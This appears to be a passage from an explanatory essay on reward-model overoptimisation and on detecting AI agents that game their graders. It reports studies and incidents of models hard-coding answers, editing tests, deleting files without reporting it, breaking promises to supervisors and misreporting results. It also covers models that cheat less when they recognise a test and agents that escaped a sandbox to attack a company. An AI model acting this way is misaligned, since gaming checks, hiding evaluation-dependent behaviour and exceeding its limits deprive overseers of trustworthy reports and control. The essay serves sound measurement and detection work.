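Suppose four replies have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gold scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The reply with the highest proxy score wins three of them, the second-highest wins two and the third-highest wins one, so the estimated gold score is (3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.5)/6, or about 0.53.

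| n | Average proxy score of the winner | Average gold score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.30 |

Four replies to one prompt are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how to compute the whole curve from one set of labels, including the point where the gold score starts to fall.

The estimator also makes better use of the replies. With 1,000 replies and n = 64, the obvious method can form only 15 separate groups, which gives 15 winners. If gold scores vary about equally among the top replies, the estimator is as precise as roughly 30 independent winners. About 99% of its weight falls on the 70 replies with the highest proxy scores, so a developer who pays people for gold judgements can skip judging most of the others.

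At n = N the estimate depends on a single reply per prompt, so it's best to keep N well above the largest n of interest. The estimator also covers only best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can produce replies that the original policy would almost never give, and reweighting the original policy's samples can't show how good those replies are.

### Would anyone use the work?

A gold reward model is still a model, but for code, a project's maintainers can say whether they would accept a change. Reed's point that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass automatic grading comes from a 2026 study that asked them. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

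The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They would have merged only 68% of these, so they were stricter than the original reviewers, or at least inconsistent with them. The study therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic grader's scores were still about 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' acceptance rates. Without it, the gap was 35 points, so skipping the human baseline would have meant blaming the models for a good deal of ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

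Some rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so the study doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable changes.

This is strong evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful the models were, but much weaker evidence of proxy divergence, which would require the benchmark to rise while acceptance stalled or fell. Both rose, though the benchmark rose 9.6 points a year faster (standard error 5.5). When the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a widening gap. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

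More recent models still do worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

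Automatic graders can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests from real software projects sometimes reject correct solutions, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change. In the SWE-bench study, maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 tasks and found only one task where the grader had rejected a valid solution.

Reviews like these are slow and expensive, and reviewers can miss faults too. A change that a maintainer would merge may still cause an outage months later.

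### Early signs in a training run

Gold judgements take time, so developers look for quicker signs that a reward model is becoming unreliable, such as disagreement among several reward models. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues trained a group of reward models on the same preferences, each from a different random starting point. They then optimised either the lowest score in the group or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. This almost eliminated overoptimisation in their best-of-n experiments.

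An invented example with five reward models shows what this can and can't catch:

| Reply | The five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Nearly random text | 4.0, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1, 9.5 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Confident falsehood | 8.9, 9.0, 9.0, 9.0, 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

The average alone would rank the nearly random text above the sound answer, and both cautious scores correct this. But all five reward models were trained on the judgments of the same people, who liked confident writing, so they all give the falsehood a high score and it ranks first by every measure. Later in 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found this problem in practice. Their ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models in each ensemble made similar errors.

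Developers can also check whether a policy's replies still resemble the ones people judged. They can easily spot a sudden rise in average length, or a phrase that starts to appear in most replies, without a gold measure. Such changes show only that the reward model is scoring unfamiliar replies. The replies may not be worse, since a policy that has learned a better way to explain fractions will also produce unfamiliar ones.

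KL divergence has the same limitation. Under a KL penalty, the reward gained per additional nat falls as the penalty weakens, even if the reward is perfect, because the best policy is always the one at which one more nat would add exactly λ of reward. The common practice of reading diminishing returns as a warning sign is therefore misleading. In Gans's example, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.035 raised the average reward by about 0.06 per nat, and lowering it further to 0.01 raised it by about 0.02 per nat. Acceptability rose over the first step and fell over the second, but the steady slowdown in reward did not reveal the change.

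Distance is much more useful alongside a few gold measurements. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n was R = d(α − βd), where R is the gain in gold score and d the square root of the KL divergence. Dividing by d gives

R/d = α − βd,

which is a straight line, so two measurements are enough to draw it. Suppose the gold score has risen by 0.45 at d = 0.5 and by 0.80 at d = 1. R/d is then 0.90 and 0.80, so α is 1.0 and β is 0.2. The gold score should peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400. A developer can therefore get a forecast of the peak from measurements at n below 10.

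The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors, however. If the true gain at d = 0.5 were 0.50 instead of 0.45, the predicted peak would move to d = 1.5. If it were 0.40, the line would be flat, with no predicted peak. Early gold measurements have to be very precise to be worth extrapolating, and the formula came from old models, so a prudent developer would use the forecast to schedule the next measurement rather than to decide when to stop.

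### Reading what the agent did

An agent that edits files and runs commands leaves a record that someone can read for signs of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files. It compared three ways of detecting this: running tests the agent hadn't seen, having a language model read the solution, and checking whether the test files had changed. It checked all three against human review.

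The language model was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Memorised answers should fail on new inputs, but a legitimate program with a bug can fail hidden tests too, so a failure doesn't show that anyone cheated. Hidden tests are more useful for detecting an inflated score than for finding out why it is inflated.

Asking the agent whether it has cheated, or would cheat, is much less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code, yet disavowed such strategies when asked and showed that they knew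 users wouldn't want them.

### Tasks that honest work can't pass

Practitioners can measure cheating without judging each solution if they use tests that no honest solution can pass. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, takes existing programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails these tests, so an agent's pass rate is its cheating rate. Vaid's faulty tests worked the same way.

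But real tasks are rarely impossible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses multi-step tasks that an agent can complete honestly but that also contain tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, working out the answer from information stored near the task, or tampering with a function that affects the evaluation. Some of the tasks are chained together to simulate longer jobs. These tasks are closer to ordinary work, but evaluators can no longer tell from a pass alone whether the agent took a shortcut, so someone has to define and detect each one.

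Both designs measure whether an agent will cheat when it can. They can't show whether the score in a particular loop has diverged from its goal, which often happens without anything most people would call cheating. A Kentucky teacher could have spent months on practice questions in the KIRIS format without helping any pupil cheat, and the school's scores would still have risen more than its pupils' reading ability.

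### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. In one scenario, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The results varied enormously:

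| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

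Most of this compares companies rather than showing a fall over time. The closest thing to a trend is the drop from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%) for its successor, Opus 5.5. Twenty-five scenarios also leave many situations untested. If they were a random sample of the situations that tempt agents to cheat, a model that cheated in none of them might still cheat in up to 11% of such situations, at 95% confidence.

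Five months earlier, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, had published a less reassuring result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or an automatic test. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to separate the grader's rewards from the developers' intentions.

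They did this by changing what a model believes. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature f, such as a particular style of loop in a program, while the developer prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy).

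If the model follows the grader, the first copy uses f more often than the second and the gap is positive. If it follows the developer, the gap is negative. Including the developer in the documents is important because a model that learned only that graders like a certain style might use it more because it assumed users like it too, or because it had recently read so much about it.

The researchers applied this to o3, an OpenAI model, at several stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, or either against a fictional EU law, so the model had not simply become more obedient to whichever authority the documents described.

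One task was more serious than a choice of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
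| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty was rewarded, and far less honest when it believed finishing the task was rewarded. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect this was because the documents discussed honesty so much, which is a good reason to look at the gap between the rates for the two sets rather than at either rate alone.

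To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tested it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the behavior less deeply.

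The result concerns what models do, not whether they reason more about graders. In separate tests, two checkpoints from the o3 family wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Someone relying on the written reasoning would therefore have missed the behaviour in at least 7% of transcripts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also cites a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. It detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but awareness alone doesn't show that the model acted on it.

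The o3 checkpoints were old by December 2026 and nobody released them in that form, so the study doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 behave this way. It also doesn't conflict with Gray Swan's figures. If a model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, and it learns that graders now penalise cheating, it will cheat less in tests. One would expect a low cheating rate both from a model that has become honest and from one that has learned which tasks are tests.

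### Whether a fall in detected cheating is a fall in cheating

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart. The experiment used a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
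|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but it also responded to the warning far more. To see how this could distort a benchmark, suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and 7% when it does. If it recognises a share t of the tests, the measured rate is

0.07t + 0.34(1 − t).

The measured cheating rate is 34% if the model recognises none of the tests, about 20% if it recognises half, and about 10% if it recognises nine out of ten. The rate falls by more than two-thirds from the first case to the last, but the model remains exactly as likely to cheat on work that it doesn't take for a test.

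On a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2 misdescribed its work, reporting numbers that differed from the ones in its code. Its descriptions sounded fine, so peralice at first suspected that the grader was flagging honest solutions. Fable 5.2 also exploited the flaws in a task from TerminalBench, an ordinary benchmark not designed as a trap. As far as peralice could tell, it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and the large improvement was confined to recognisable traps. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

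In its own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, Anthropic also found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice. These signs appeared in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The forum user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

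Some of the improvement is probably real, but how much is unknown. Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Fable 5.1 even without the warning, though it may have identified the task as a test. Opus 5.5 reported every faulty test in Vaid's experiments when it could have copied a cheat. A fall in detected cheating is good evidence of a fall in cheating only if the rate is also low on tasks without signs of being tests. The simplest check is to run the same task with and without those signs. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the released models would be a better check, but far more work.

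Failures outside the test environment are also evidence that a proxy has diverged, but they come late. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

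### When the proxy rises and the gold measure stays flat

Suppose a company trains a coding agent against automatic tests on 500 fixed tasks, and in one month the agent's pass rate rises from 70% to 82%. Each month, engineers also review the agent's work on a random sample of 100 of those tasks and record the share of changes that pass the tests and that they would merge. Over the same month, that share rises from 48% to 49%.

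The company should first check whether the gold measure is really flat. With 100 reviews a month, the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If passing changes were as good as before, the share that engineers would merge should have risen by 8 points to about 56%, an increase too small for the review to distinguish from no change. To detect it reliably, engineers would need to review about 600 changes from each version, which few companies would pay for.

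A more focused review takes much less work. Suppose the new version passes 75 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 15 that the old one passed. The increase in the score comes from those 75, so engineers should read them all. They should also read both versions' work on some tasks that both pass, without knowing which version wrote what, in case the new version has become worse at those. They used to merge about 69% of passing changes. The newly passed tasks are probably harder than average, so merging 45 of the 75 (60%) would be encouraging and would suggest that the flat reading was probably bad luck. If they would merge only 12, most of the increase in the score was worthless.

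It also helps to include in the review some human-written changes that the company merged in the past and has been happy with. If engineers would now merge only half of those, the agent's 49% may already be as high as this review can go. The company then needs a better gold measure before it can conclude anything about the proxy.

If the newly passing changes really are bad, the next step depends on why they were rejected. Hard-coded answers or edited test files mean that the agent is cheating. The company should then block those methods, give the agent some impossible tasks with and without a sign that they are tests, and go back to a version from before the cheating began, since the policies that Wolf and colleagues kept training after overoptimisation never recovered. If the changes fail on inputs that the tests don't cover, engineers can add tests for those inputs and keep all the old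 tests. If the changes work but nobody wants to maintain them, the proxy doesn't measure something the company values, and more tests of the same kind won't help. The company could make readability part of the agent's goal, but any automatic readability score would be another proxy that engineers would have to check against their own judgement.
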